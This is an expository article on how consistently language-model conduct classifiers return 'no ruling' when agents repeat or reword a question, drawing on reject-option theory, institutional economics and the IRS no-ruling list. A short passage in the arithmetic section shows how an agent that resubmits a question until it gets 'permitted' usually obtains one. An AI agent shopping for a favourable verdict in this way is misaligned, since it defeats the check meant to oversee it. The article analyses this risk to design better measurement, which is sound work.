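# Stability of language-model abstention across paraphrases and repeated queries

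## What it means for a model to decline to rule

An AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model and carries out tasks with little supervision, such as ordering stock, signing off deliveries and answering complaints. When it is unclear whether the rules allow a step, the agent can send a description of the step to a second model, called a conduct classifier, before acting. The classifier compares the description with a set of rules and returns one of three verdicts. "Permitted" lets the agent go ahead, "forbidden" stops it, and "no ruling", which is an abstention, hands the decision back to the agent or to the person it works for. The stability of abstention is the degree to which a classifier that has answered "no ruling" gives that answer again when the same question is repeated, reworded or placed in a different context.

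In a paper for a symposium of the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose a service that agents would query while they work to learn what a community accepts. Citizen assemblies, expert panels or digital juries would write down those norms. The service would be a classification institution, meaning one whose public labelling of conduct as acceptable or punishable coordinates how a group responds to it. Their formal scheme has only two labels, permissible and impermissible, but they also argue that rules always contain gaps and ambiguities, and they want a way to send hard cases to a human jury. A third verdict, declining to rule, marks those cases.

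### The supplier question

One of their scenarios, slightly adapted, serves as an example throughout. A large retailer has told its purchasing agent to choose suppliers on price, quality and their record of honouring contracts. The agent then comes across a wave of accusations and asks the classifier:

> Many people on social media accuse our supplier of not paying its taxes. May I drop the supplier?

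Suppose the retailer's rules let the agent drop a supplier that a court has found guilty of breaking the law, and contain nothing about accusations. They also contain no default for cases they do not mention. "No ruling" is then a reasonable verdict, and probably the right one. Here are two paraphrases:

> Many social media users are accusing our supplier of not paying tax. Is it acceptable for me to stop buying from it?

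> Am I allowed to end our dealings with a supplier when lots of people on social media say it hasn't paid its taxes?

And here is a near-variant, which changes a material fact:

> A lower court has found our supplier guilty of not paying its taxes. May I drop the supplier?

A paraphrase can change the wording of a question but keeps every fact on which the correct verdict depends. The near-variant is a different question, even though it shares its closing sentence with the original and looks more like it than the second paraphrase does. Under the retailer's rules, the verdict should change to "permitted". People writing test items can easily mistake such a variant for a paraphrase. For example, "May I drop a supplier that doesn't pay its taxes?" turns an allegation into a fact, though it reads like a shorter version of the original, so a classifier that changed its verdict in response would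 be correct.

Researchers on abstention have begun to write test items in matched pairs. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) take a sentence template and change only the part that should determine whether the model abstains. For example, "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" has one answer, but removing the year makes the question ambiguous because more than one film has that title. If a model answers one question in the pair and abstains on the other, the changed part is the obvious explanation.

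### Refusals, hedges and requests for facts

A classifier might also reply to the supplier question, "I can't help with decisions about suppliers." This is a refusal, in which the model declines to carry out the request and the agent gets no verdict. A hedged answer, such as "Probably permitted, though the accusations could be false", still contains a ruling, and an agent that reads it will likely drop the supplier. The classifier might instead ask whether a court or tax authority has confirmed the accusations. A request for more facts withholds a ruling for now but identifies the information needed to make one, whereas a bare "no ruling" may be final.

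Most of the research literature defines abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, defines it as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum. It lists five forms: the model says it cannot assist, disputes the query, offers several perspectives without a preference, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or gives no concrete answer because it lacks knowledge or certainty. For a conduct classifier, the answer with a disclaimer would be a ruling and "cannot assist" would be a refusal. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test set of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, excludes refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright, which brings its definition closer to "no ruling", but it also counts replies that communicate uncertainty or caveats. The grading prompt in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves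 Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a request for clarification as an abstention, while *Abstain-R1* (2026) separates the two and trains a model with one reward for abstaining and another for a correct clarification afterwards.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts and treats a hedge as a softener that accompanies a refusal. It also codes each reply by what it delivered, because models sometimes state a refusal and then do the task anyway. The same caution applies to a classifier that writes "I cannot rule on this" and then explains why the agent should go ahead.

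These differences affect how stable a model appears. Under a broad definition, a model that answers "no ruling" on Monday and "permitted, with reservations" on Tuesday has abstained twice and counts as stable, even though the agent would have waited on Monday and dropped the supplier on Tuesday. Grading also adds noise. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model to decide which replies were abstentions, and it was 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample. If such a grader mislabelled 12% of replies at random, it would give different labels to two replies that both abstained about 21% of the time (2 × 0.12 × 0.88), with no change in the model under test. A classifier that must choose one of three fixed verdicts avoids this problem, so figures from free-text studies apply to it only in part.

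### Reasons for abstaining

The same "no ruling" can have quite different causes:

- **Missing facts.** The rules would settle the case if the agent supplied more, e.g. whether a court has ruled.
- **Unclear rule.** All the facts are in, but the rules have a gap or point both ways. This is the supplier case as described above.
- **Contested values.** People in the community disagree on whether a business should act on public accusations at all.
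- **Model uncertainty.** The rules do settle the case, and the classifier cannot work out how.
- **Excluded subject.** The operator has told the classifier not to rule on, say, tax disputes.

Kirichenko and colleagues offer a usable distinction between missing facts and an unclear rule. In their "underspecified context" scenario, more information would make the question answerable, as when someone asks for a dog's dose of a drug given per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. In "answer unknown", further details would not help. A separate "subjective" scenario covers questions that depend on personal viewpoint. Wen and colleagues use three broader categories (the query, the model's knowledge and human values), and their system abstains fully if any one of them provides a reason to. An excluded subject fits best with what Li and colleagues call policy-based non-compliance, where the model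 cites its own guidelines. They separate this from ethics-based non-compliance, where the model condemns the act itself.

Some reasons for abstaining probably survive repetition better than others. A gap in the rules or an operator's ban on a topic remains however often the question is asked, while uncertainty in the model seems much more likely to vary with the wording. It would therefore help to know the reason for a given abstention, but a model's own account is weak evidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sorted 44 "I don't know" replies by the reason they gave. In 59% the model cited time or effort, and in 23% it said that the problem was too hard. The mix also shifted with the penalty for wrong answers in training. Effort dominated at low penalties, and difficulty appeared more often at the highest. Forty-four replies is a small sample, but the shift suggests that the stated reason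 depends partly on incentives.

There is also some evidence that the causes of abstention overlap inside the model. For each of three causes (ambiguous queries, unknown entities and harmful requests), Itai and colleagues measured the difference between a model's average internal activity on questions that call for abstention and on matched questions that do not. Adding this difference to the model's activity during a reply made it abstain more often, and subtracting it made it abstain less often. The difference for one cause also affected how often the model abstained for the others. Their main model has only 4 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the models that agents would consult in practice. If it does, a word that hints at harm could push a classifier towards "no ruling" on a question whose only defect is a missing fact.

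### Classification with a reject option

Engineers faced a version of this choice long before language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In 1970 he published the general trade-off between error and rejection. Under this approach, a classifier should abstain only when guessing carries a larger expected penalty than abstaining.

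Let *p* be the classifier's probability that the rules permit the action. A wrong ruling costs 1 and an abstention costs *c*. Answering "permitted" then has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, answering "forbidden" costs *p*, and "no ruling" costs *c* whatever the truth is. Choosing the cheapest gives Chow's rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states for two classes in this form:

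$$
\text{verdict} =
\begin{cases}
\text{permitted} & \text{if } p > 1 - c \\
\text{no ruling} & \text{if } c \le p \le 1 - c \\
\text{forbidden} & \text{if } p < c
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose a wrong ruling has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of *c* = 0.2. The classifier then permits when the probability that permitting is correct is above 0.8, forbids when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Lowering *c* widens the middle band. The band disappears once *c* exceeds one half, because choosing the more probable of two options has an expected penalty of at most one half.

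Coverage is the share of questions on which the classifier gives a ruling, and selective risk is the average loss on those rulings. A classifier that rules on 60 questions out of 100 and gets 3 of them wrong has a coverage of 60% and an error rate of 5% on those rulings. A stricter threshold usually lowers both errors and coverage. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the case typically lies close to the line between two labels, as the supplier question might. In novelty rejection, the case resembles little or nothing in the training data, which could happen if the accusations concerned a tax introduced last month.

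The rule also shows how verdicts can be unstable. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and the classifier's estimate of *p* is 0.79 on one wording and 0.81 on another. That small difference changes the verdict from "no ruling" to "permitted". A borderline question is one that sits near a threshold like this. A direct jump from "permitted" to "forbidden" should be rarer than a move into or out of abstention, because the estimate has to cross the whole "no ruling" band between them. The classical theory does not penalize such flips. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a classifier exactly at the threshold can abstain or answer arbitrarily, even choosing at random each time, without affecting its expected loss.

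Chow's rule only partly fits a language model. The model may write "no ruling" without comparing any probability with a threshold. More seriously, the rule treats abstention as a way to avoid mistakes about a right answer that exists. That suits cases where the model is uncertain, but where the rules have a gap, "no ruling" is itself the right answer, and a classifier could be entirely confident of it. Wen and colleagues make the related point that confidence is a poor guide to whether a query is answerable at all.

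### Sampling, wording and context

A verdict can change between two askings for three reasons, even when the facts and the rules stay the same.

*Sampling* is variation on identical input. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield "no ruling" once and "permitted" the next time. Each such answer is a draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and Kirichenko and colleagues used 0.8, which allows plenty of variation. Itai and colleagues ran every question three times with different random seeds and reported the average abstention rate and its spread. That is good practice for their purpose, but these figures can hide changes in which questions the model abstains on. A model that abstains on half the questions in every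 run has a steady rate, whether it abstains on the same half each time or a different one.

*Wording* is the difference between the supplier question and its two paraphrases. *Context* is everything else the model reads: the operator's instructions, the answer options and their order, and earlier turns of the conversation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) described when to abstain. *CLEAR* (2026), a medical study, compared 17 models with the option to decline phrased as "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". These phrases differ slightly in meaning, so some change in behaviour between them would be legitimate.

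Sampling is present in nearly every test of the other two. If the original wording gets "no ruling" and the first paraphrase gets "permitted", the change in wording may be responsible, or a second draw on the original might also have come out "permitted". Distinguishing between these explanations requires more than one answer per wording.

### Stability is not correctness

A classifier that answers "no ruling" to everything is perfectly stable across repetitions, paraphrases and changes of context, but it is useless because the agent learns nothing by asking. Its coverage is zero, and selective risk, as Franc and colleagues define it, is undefined at zero coverage, so the classifier has no error rate to report. A classifier that always answers "permitted" is equally stable and much more dangerous.

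Any stability figure therefore needs a companion measure that penalises abstention on questions the model should answer. Itai and colleagues report the abstention rate on questions that call for abstention beside the rate on questions that do not, and a classifier that always abstains would score 100% on both. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) poses the same multiple-choice question with and without the correct answer among the options, and counts an abstention as false when the correct answer was included. The court ruling in the supplier example allows a similar check. A classifier should answer "no ruling" for the original and both paraphrases, but not for the near-variant. If it abstains on all four, its agreement across the first three is very weak evidence that it has understood the rules.

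The opposite fault, answering when it should abstain, seems to be more common, at least in general question answering. When the models in *AbstentionBench* abstained, they were usually right to, but they often failed to abstain when they should have. Abstention on the unanswerable questions ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another, and extra training for reasoning reduced it by 24% on average. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still calls the abstention abilities of current models poor, but it bases this on the same survey and benchmark rather than on new measurements. A model with this fault might permit the agent to drop the supplier on every draw and in every wording, in which case repeating the question would never expose the mistake.

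## Theory: what an unstable "no ruling" does to those who rely on it

When a classifier wavers between "no ruling" and "permitted", the agent that asked has a problem. Other people may have a larger one, because they also rely on a public verdict on conduct to decide how to respond to that conduct. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, describe this process with a small game-theoretic model. The model doesn't involve computers and has only two verdicts, but it explains why different askers need the same answer.

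### Two buyers and a boycott

The model has one seller and two buyers, A and B, who trade indefinitely. In each period the seller may get a chance to save money on one buyer's order, for example by switching to a cheaper delivery company. That buyer may or may not regard the change as a breach of the deal, and nobody else can predict which, because each buyer judges by private reasoning about its own business. There are no courts or police, so the only penalty is a boycott, which relies on both buyers refusing to buy in the same period. Buyer A must therefore give up a profitable purchase over a wrong done to B, even though A does not care what happens to B.

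This cannot work if each buyer goes by its own judgement, since neither A nor the seller knows what B counts as a wrong. An institution that publicly announces whether a delivery was wrongful solves this part of the problem, even if it cannot punish anyone. It only has to condemn enough of the conduct that the buyers object to, and they do not have to share its views.

How much is enough follows from the payoffs. A properly delivered good is worth *V* to a buyer, who pays *P* for it. In any period there is a probability *θ* that the seller gets a chance to cheat that buyer, who then receives nothing of value. Profit in the next period counts for *δ* times as much as profit today. Suppose the institution condemns a share *r* of the acts that the buyer considers wrongful, and that a boycott now would deter those acts from then on. The buyer gains by joining the boycott when

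$$
r \;\ge\; \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{(1-\theta)V-P}{\theta V}
$$

The second fraction is the profit the buyer gives up during the boycott divided by the buyer's expected loss per period from cheating. If *V* is 100, *P* is 70, *θ* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.9, then *r* must be at least 22%. A buyer can thus have good reason to support an institution that overlooks most of the wrongs done to the buyer.

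Once the seller has cheated, a boycott does not bring the money back, so buyers need another reason to carry out the threat. Hadfield and Weingast answer that the others are watching. If B keeps buying after the institution has condemned the seller, A and the seller conclude that B no longer finds the institution worth supporting. A then stops boycotting too, and the seller can cheat both of them. Each buyer therefore joins the boycott to keep the others from drawing that conclusion.

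For this to work, the institution needs attributes that resemble those legal philosophers list under the rule of law. Its classifications must be stable, because a boycott today is worthwhile only if the same standards apply tomorrow. They must be general enough for buyers to work out how the institution would treat a new case. They must be clear and unique, so that everyone reaches the same answer about a given delivery. The reasoning must also be impersonal, meaning that the result does not depend on who applies it. A classifier that answers "no ruling" to one paraphrase and "permitted" to another fails this last requirement in an unusual way, because its result depends on who worded the question.

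The formal proof assumes that all parties reach the same classification. Hadfield and Weingast discuss informally what happens when classifications differ. If B stays out of a boycott, A cannot tell whether B has lost faith in the institution or classified the delivery differently. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that buyers might tolerate several failed boycotts before giving up, but they expect the limits to be potentially sharp, and they prove neither point. The theory therefore gives a reason to worry about unstable verdicts but does not establish how much instability a group can survive.

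### A service that agents can query

The query service proposed for AI agents applies this theory to software. The body behind it is called a Model Specification Institution. People chosen through democratic procedures would write a specification document that sets out the norms. The institution would use this document to produce authoritative examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and reward models, which are programs that score an agent's behaviour during training.

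An association of retailers might use such an institution to commit its members' agents to ignoring political pressure when they choose suppliers. If a local politician then urged an agent to drop a supplier that had opposed his re-election, the agent might be able to decide from the document alone. If he accused the supplier of unfair labour practices instead, the agent might have to ask the query service. The service could refer the question to a human jury, or predict what such a jury would decide, with regular checks of its predictions against real cases.

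Sampling adds noise to a language model's predictions. Agents may also consult the institution in different ways. One may have learned the norms in training, another may read the document, and another may query the service. The classification is unique only if all of them reach the same verdict.

Hadfield and Weingast doubted that an institution could work by answering queries alone. They expected this to be expensive, to force askers to reveal private information, and eventually to exhaust the capacity of whoever answered. They preferred public reasoning that anyone could apply without asking. A language model largely removes the limit on capacity, but it does not supply public reasoning that gives every user the same result.

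Agents might instead learn a group's norms by watching what it punishes, as people do. Current models seem to be bad at this. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer among agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. A newcomer that broke the rule got the reply "No response." Newcomers that had only a record of earlier rounds to learn from largely failed to follow the rule, even when they ran on a frontier model. Added components for inferring norms helped, though unevenly, and the agents also copied group habits unrelated to the rule. The rules were arbitrary by design, so agents may cope better with familiar business norms. Still, an agent that gets inconsistent answers from a classifier probably cannot count on working out the norm itself.

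### What each party could infer from "no ruling"

In Hadfield and Weingast's model the institution always has an answer, so adding "no ruling" as a third verdict extends their theory. Suppose everyone who asks the supplier question gets "no ruling" every time. The purchasing agent then learns that the institution has not settled whether accusations on social media justify dropping a supplier. The agent can take the question to a person at the retailer or, if its instructions allow, drop the supplier at its own risk, knowing that it can't later cite a ruling that permitted this.

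Other firms also learn from "no ruling" that the institution has given them no grounds for refusing to deal with the retailer if it drops the supplier. Each can expect that the others, lacking the same grounds, will not refuse either. A firm that disapproves of the retailer's behaviour may still stop dealing with it, but that is the firm's own decision. "Permitted" would have much the same immediate effect on these firms. After "no ruling", however, the institution could still decide that accusations alone are not enough, and the retailer would have no earlier permission to rely on.

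*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of coordination as a correlated equilibrium. Everyone takes their cue about what to punish from the same institution, and nobody gains by departing from its classification while the others follow it. "No ruling" can also serve as a cue, provided that everyone receives it and it has a stated default. If half the firms read it as permission and half as prohibition, even a perfectly stable "no ruling" will not coordinate them.

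### Lists published in advance

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has long declined to rule on some questions. Taxpayers can ask it in writing how the law applies to a planned transaction, and it answers with a letter ruling. Each year it also publishes a list of subjects on which it will not rule. The current domestic list is in the *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (IRS, 2025), and a separate list covers international matters (IRS, 2026).

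On the domestic list, the IRS declines some subjects more firmly than others. It will not rule on whether compensation is reasonable in amount, whether a transfer is a gift, or whether the main purpose of a swimming pool is medical care. On other subjects it does "not ordinarily" rule, so a taxpayer must show unique and compelling reasons for an exception. It has also suspended rulings on some matters while it studies them. A taxpayer can look all this up before spending anything on a request, and so can a business partner or a competitor. Rewording the question does not help, because the list covers the subject itself.

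The IRS also declines case by case. It warns that the list is incomplete and that it may refuse whenever the circumstances of a case warrant it. It does not report these refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether two taxpayers with the same question got the same treatment. The IRS promises that if it declines because it lacks resources, it will treat everyone who asks about that issue consistently and will consider adding the issue to the list. It does not make the same promise for its other reasons.

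The absence of an official ruling can be hard to interpret. The IRS generally refuses to issue "comfort rulings", its term for rulings on points that published law already settles clearly. Such a refusal means nearly the opposite of one made because the law is unclear. When IRS staff are about to rule against a taxpayer, they first tell the taxpayer their conclusion and offer a chance to withdraw the request. If the taxpayer withdraws, outsiders see no ruling, although the staff had reached a view. The IRS is more careful when it will not rule on one point in a transaction. It may rule on the rest, and its letter then states that it did not consider that point and expresses no opinion on it. A conduct classifier could use similar wording.

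A classifier's operator could copy the list by fixing the topics on which the classifier must abstain. This would make abstention much steadier within those topics, though someone or something would still have to recognise which questions belong to them. "Is this salary reasonable?" plainly falls under an entry about reasonable compensation, but "Can I pay my brother $300,000 to run the warehouse?" might go unrecognised. A list also cannot cover gaps that nobody has noticed, which is where an agent would most need an answer.

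A published list can still be revised, and stability has to allow for this because a community must be able to change its norms. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the institution may deliberately revise its classifications as long as people can still use today's announcements to predict tomorrow's. The IRS changed its practice in mid-2026. WICPA's *IRS establishes program for rulings on significant issues* (2026) describes a programme under which taxpayers can request rulings on certain significant points of corporate tax law. Western CPE, a provider of courses for accountants, reports that the programme modifies the no-ruling list and covers requests sent after May 5, 2026. Such a change has a date and applies to everyone from then on. By contrast, a classifier that returns "no ruling" at ten o'clock and "permitted" five minutes later has changed its output without anyone deciding to revise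 the norm.

### The arithmetic of asking again

Suppose a question has an abstention propensity of 0.7, so that each draw returns "no ruling" with probability 0.7 and a ruling otherwise, and suppose draws are independent. Two agents that each ask once will disagree about whether a ruling exists 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An agent that asks five times will get at least one ruling 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Ten agents that each ask once will all get "no ruling" only 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

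| Abstention propensity | Two askers disagree on whether a ruling exists | Five tries yield at least one ruling | Ten observers all see "no ruling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 83% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 41% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 90% |

A propensity of 0.9 may be good enough for a single asker, but not for a group of ten, who would all get the same "no ruling" only about a third of the time. For all ten to get it 95% of the time, the propensity would have to be about 0.995.

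The rulings that are given can also contradict each other. Suppose the remaining 0.3 is split into 0.2 for "permitted" and 0.1 for "forbidden". An agent that keeps asking until it gets "permitted" will succeed within five tries 67% of the time. The agent need not be dishonest, since software often resends a request when it gets no usable answer, and a developer may well have treated "no ruling" as unusable. If ten observers each ask once, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets "permitted" and another gets "forbidden".

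Suppose the agent asks once, records the answer "permitted", and drops the supplier. An auditor who repeats the question the next day has a 70% chance of getting "no ruling" and might reasonably suspect that the agent invented its permission. Stored copies of each answer would clear the agent, but they would not show which answer the institution endorses.

In the boycott model, suppose the two buyers ask separately about a delivery, and each gets "no ruling" with probability 0.7 and "forbidden" otherwise. Both boycott 9% of the time, and neither does 49% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, one buyer boycotts alone. That buyer loses a period's profit without the joint boycott that was supposed to deter the seller, and may take the other buyer's absence as a sign that the system has collapsed. A steady "no ruling" would avoid both problems because neither buyer would boycott.

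These figures assume that draws are independent and all have the same propensity. If the service stored its first answer and returned it to everyone who sent the same text, askers would always agree, but a single chance "permitted" would then go to all of them. An average of 0.7 across many questions is also compatible with perfect stability, since the classifier might abstain on the same 70% of them every time. For a given average, disagreement is greatest when all questions have the same propensity, so 42% is the ceiling for an average of 0.7. Finding where real classifiers fall between zero and that ceiling requires repeated draws on individual questions.

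Two judges can read the same clause differently, and the same judge may read it differently in different years. But institutions staffed by people have ways of limiting this inconsistency, so a classifier that is only as consistent as human judges may not be good enough without similar limits. Taxpayers who ask the IRS for a ruling must disclose whether they or a related party have asked about the same or a similar issue before, including requests that ended without a ruling. They generally pay a fee, and the IRS will not rule on hypothetical situations or alternative plans, so they cannot submit five versions of a transaction to see which one passes. Court decisions can be appealed, and there is usually one top court that settles the question.

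*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes further differences between models and human interpreters. Models are cheap and always available, so one system's habits affect a very large number of decisions. People tend to treat a model's polished answer as final, whereas they may treat a colleague's opinion as something to think about. A model's interpretation also usually has no identifiable author and no procedure for challenging it. The paper does not measure how often people or models contradict themselves, so it leaves open which is more consistent. But its comparison suggests that the same rate of inconsistency would do more damage in a free service that answers within seconds. A conduct classifier could adopt some human safeguards, such as a rule that agents disclose earlier queries or a public record of past rulings.

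### Two boundaries instead of one

A toy model shows where a propensity like 0.7 might come from. The classifier gives each question a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the rules count against the action. It answers "forbidden" above 0.6, "permitted" below 0.4 and "no ruling" in between. This is Chow's rule with the penalty for abstaining set at 0.4 times the penalty for a wrong ruling. Each draw adds normally distributed noise to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

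A question with a true score of 0.62 should get "forbidden", but it is only 0.4 standard deviations above the boundary, so noise pushes its score below 0.6, and into "no ruling", about 34% of the time. A question that scores 0.75 is three standard deviations above the boundary and gets "no ruling" about once in 740 draws. A question with a true score of about 0.574 would have an abstention propensity of 0.7.

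With only two verdicts and a single boundary at 0.5, the question at 0.62 would get "forbidden" in over 99% of draws. Adding a third verdict replaces that boundary with two new ones, one of which is close to this question. The change makes the verdict more stable for a question at exactly 0.5, which used to get "permitted" half the time and "forbidden" the other half, and now gets "no ruling" about 95% of the time.

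If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, adding a second boundary to allow for "no ruling" raises the rate at which two draws on the same question disagree from about 6% to about 11%. With one boundary, every disagreement is a contradiction between "permitted" and "forbidden". With two, only about one pair of draws in 10,000 is contradictory in this way, and nearly all other disagreements are over whether there is a ruling. The third verdict is therefore well worth the extra disagreement for an agent that stops and asks a person whenever it sees "no ruling", but not for observers who need to know whether a ruling exists at all.

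The numbers are only illustrative, and real classifiers may behave differently. A paraphrase can shift the score itself, and more draws on one wording would not reveal that shift. Like Chow's rule, the model also cannot represent a confident "no ruling" where the rules have a gap, as in the supplier question.

When a question lies close to a boundary, a mixture of verdicts shows that the case is hard, and forcing the classifier to give one steady answer would conceal this. That is a reason to let verdicts vary, but an agent that asks once never sees the mixture. It sees "forbidden", stated as firmly as in an easy case. The mixture is also difficult to interpret. A question at 0.62 with noise of 0.05 gets "forbidden" in about 66% of draws, and so does a question at 0.70 with noise of 0.25, since both lie 0.4 standard deviations above the boundary. The first is a hard case, while the second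 is a fairly clear case judged by an erratic classifier. The only sign of this difference is that the second also gets "permitted" in about one draw out of nine. An operator that wanted to be open about hard cases could take many draws itself and publish the split along with a single official verdict, so that everyone would at least see the same thing.

### Steady answers to contested questions

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives a reason to be careful about treating a steady answer as the goal, as the discussion so far has done. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts", and in 2023 it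 used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue instead of having people review each book.

The supplier question can easily become such a case. Suppose the retailer's rules forbid dealing with firms that use "unfair" labour practices, and the agent asks about a supplier that gives its staff two days' notice of their shifts. People disagree in good faith about whether that is unfair. A classifier that answered "forbidden" in every draw and for every wording would have a flip rate of zero. But it would also have decided a dispute that the retailer's community had not, and its consistency would make the decision look like settled fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry in particular that borderline cases disappear once a system has to give each one a definite label. They also expect a model's first interpretation to become entrenched as other people and systems reuse it.

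Inconsistent rulings don't show the people who rely on them that a word's meaning is disputed. If one retailer is told "forbidden" and another "permitted", each may treat its own answer as the accepted meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues list this as a separate harm, in which people lose a shared understanding of a term because systems interpret it differently for different groups. Of the three verdicts, only "no ruling" shows that the question is unsettled, and only if everyone receives it.

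Hadfield and Weingast regard ambiguity mainly as a problem, because people who classify the same act differently cannot act together, and they want an authority to resolve it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues regard ambiguity as partly useful, because it can prompt people to deliberate and let groups with different aims cooperate under a common word. They accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be of any use. Their argument is conceptual, and they give examples but no estimate of how often the harm occurs. The two positions are closest on procedure. Hadfield and Weingast expect a lasting institution to reason in public and hear from the people affected before it settles a case, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to models largely because models skip that step. On either view, a question about two days' notice should go to people who can argue about it, but a classifier that abstains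 on only some draws will send only some askers to them.

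## How to measure the stability of abstention

In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) call changes between repeated runs "randomness inconsistency" and changes between rewordings "paraphrase inconsistency". To tell them apart, an experiment has to run each wording more than once as well as vary the wording.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, the tester combines every wording of a question with every context and takes several draws from each combination, or cell. For a conduct classifier the steps could be:

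1. Write the questions with the rules at hand, and record the correct verdict for each before running the model. Include plenty of questions that call for "no ruling", and near-variants that don't.
2. Write several paraphrases of each question and have people check them against the rules.
3. Choose the contexts, e.g. the standard instructions, the same instructions with the answer options reversed, and the same instructions after an unrelated exchange.
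4. Submit every wording in every context several times. Start a new session each time and switch off any cache, since a stored answer would make the draws look identical.
5. Keep the raw reply as well as the label.

Testing 200 questions in every combination of five wordings and three contexts, with 20 draws per combination, takes 60,000 calls. Testing every combination requires many calls, but a tester who changed the wording and the order of the options at the same time could not tell which had changed the verdict, and would miss a paraphrase that gets "permitted" only when "permitted" is listed first.

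On a small budget, it is probably better to cut draws than wordings. Two draws per cell are enough to estimate how often repeated draws disagree across a large set of questions, but judging an individual question takes many more. An abstention rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 draws and 5 points with 100.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested AI agents in three simulated jobs, such as monitoring an industrial site for leaks. In each job, the agent either took a particular action or held back. They combined five full paraphrases of each job with five levels of one morally relevant quantity, such as the harm from a spill, and took 100 draws from each of the 25 resulting cells. They counted waiting for a human as holding back, so abstention had no category of its own. Their formulas still work for a conduct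 classifier if the two outcomes are "no ruling" and "any ruling".

Repeated draws are still necessary at temperature zero. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used deterministic decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next piece of text, to rule out sampling as a cause of changed answers. But Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent harmful requests to small open models five times each at temperature zero, and the replies often differed. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. Larsen suspects that rounding differences in the graphics processors caused the variation. When the text differed, the label usually stayed the same but sometimes changed.

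### Flip rate, majority share and pairwise disagreement

The flip rate, the share of questions whose verdict is not the same in every draw, is easy to explain. It also rises with the number of draws, because one odd answer is enough to count as a flip. If a question has an abstention propensity of *p*, the probability that *n* independent draws contain both a "no ruling" and a ruling is

$$
1 - p^n - (1-p)^n
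$$

| Abstention propensity | 2 draws | 5 draws | 20 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

A question that gets "no ruling" 99% of the time would usually pass as stable in a test with five draws but fail in one with 100. Flip rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same number of draws. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 8B changed its response category on 23.6% of prompts over five draws at the highest temperature. Pooling 20 draws from four temperatures gave 27.3%, even though the flip rate was lower at each of the other three temperatures.

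The number of categories also affects the measured flip rate. Larsen sorted replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance, and on average 24.9% of prompts flipped. The rate fell to 17.8% when he counted partial answers as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals. The toy model with two boundaries showed the same effect.

The majority share is the fraction of draws that return the most common verdict. Larsen calls it the Safety Stability Index and treats a prompt as unstable below 0.8, a threshold he concedes is somewhat arbitrary. With three verdicts, the majority share can't fall below one third. Using few draws inflates it: if a question gets "no ruling" half the time and "permitted" otherwise, the expected majority share is 0.69 with five draws but 0.54 with 100. The measure also doesn't distinguish between verdicts, so 80% "no ruling" and 20% "permitted" scores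 the same as 80% "permitted" and 20% "forbidden".

Pairwise disagreement is the probability that two draws differ. If each draw is classed only as "no ruling" or a ruling, this probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gave the earlier 42% for a propensity *p* of 0.7. The table's two-draw column lists these values, which don't grow as the tester adds draws. A tester who sees *x* abstentions in *n* draws can estimate pairwise disagreement as 2*x*(*n* − *x*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), the share of all possible pairs that disagree.

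With three verdicts, the probability that two draws differ is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. A question that gets "no ruling" 70% of the time, "permitted" 20% and "forbidden" 10% has a pairwise disagreement of 46%. Of this, 42 percentage points come from pairs in which only one draw gives a ruling, and 4 come from pairs in which the two rulings contradict each other.

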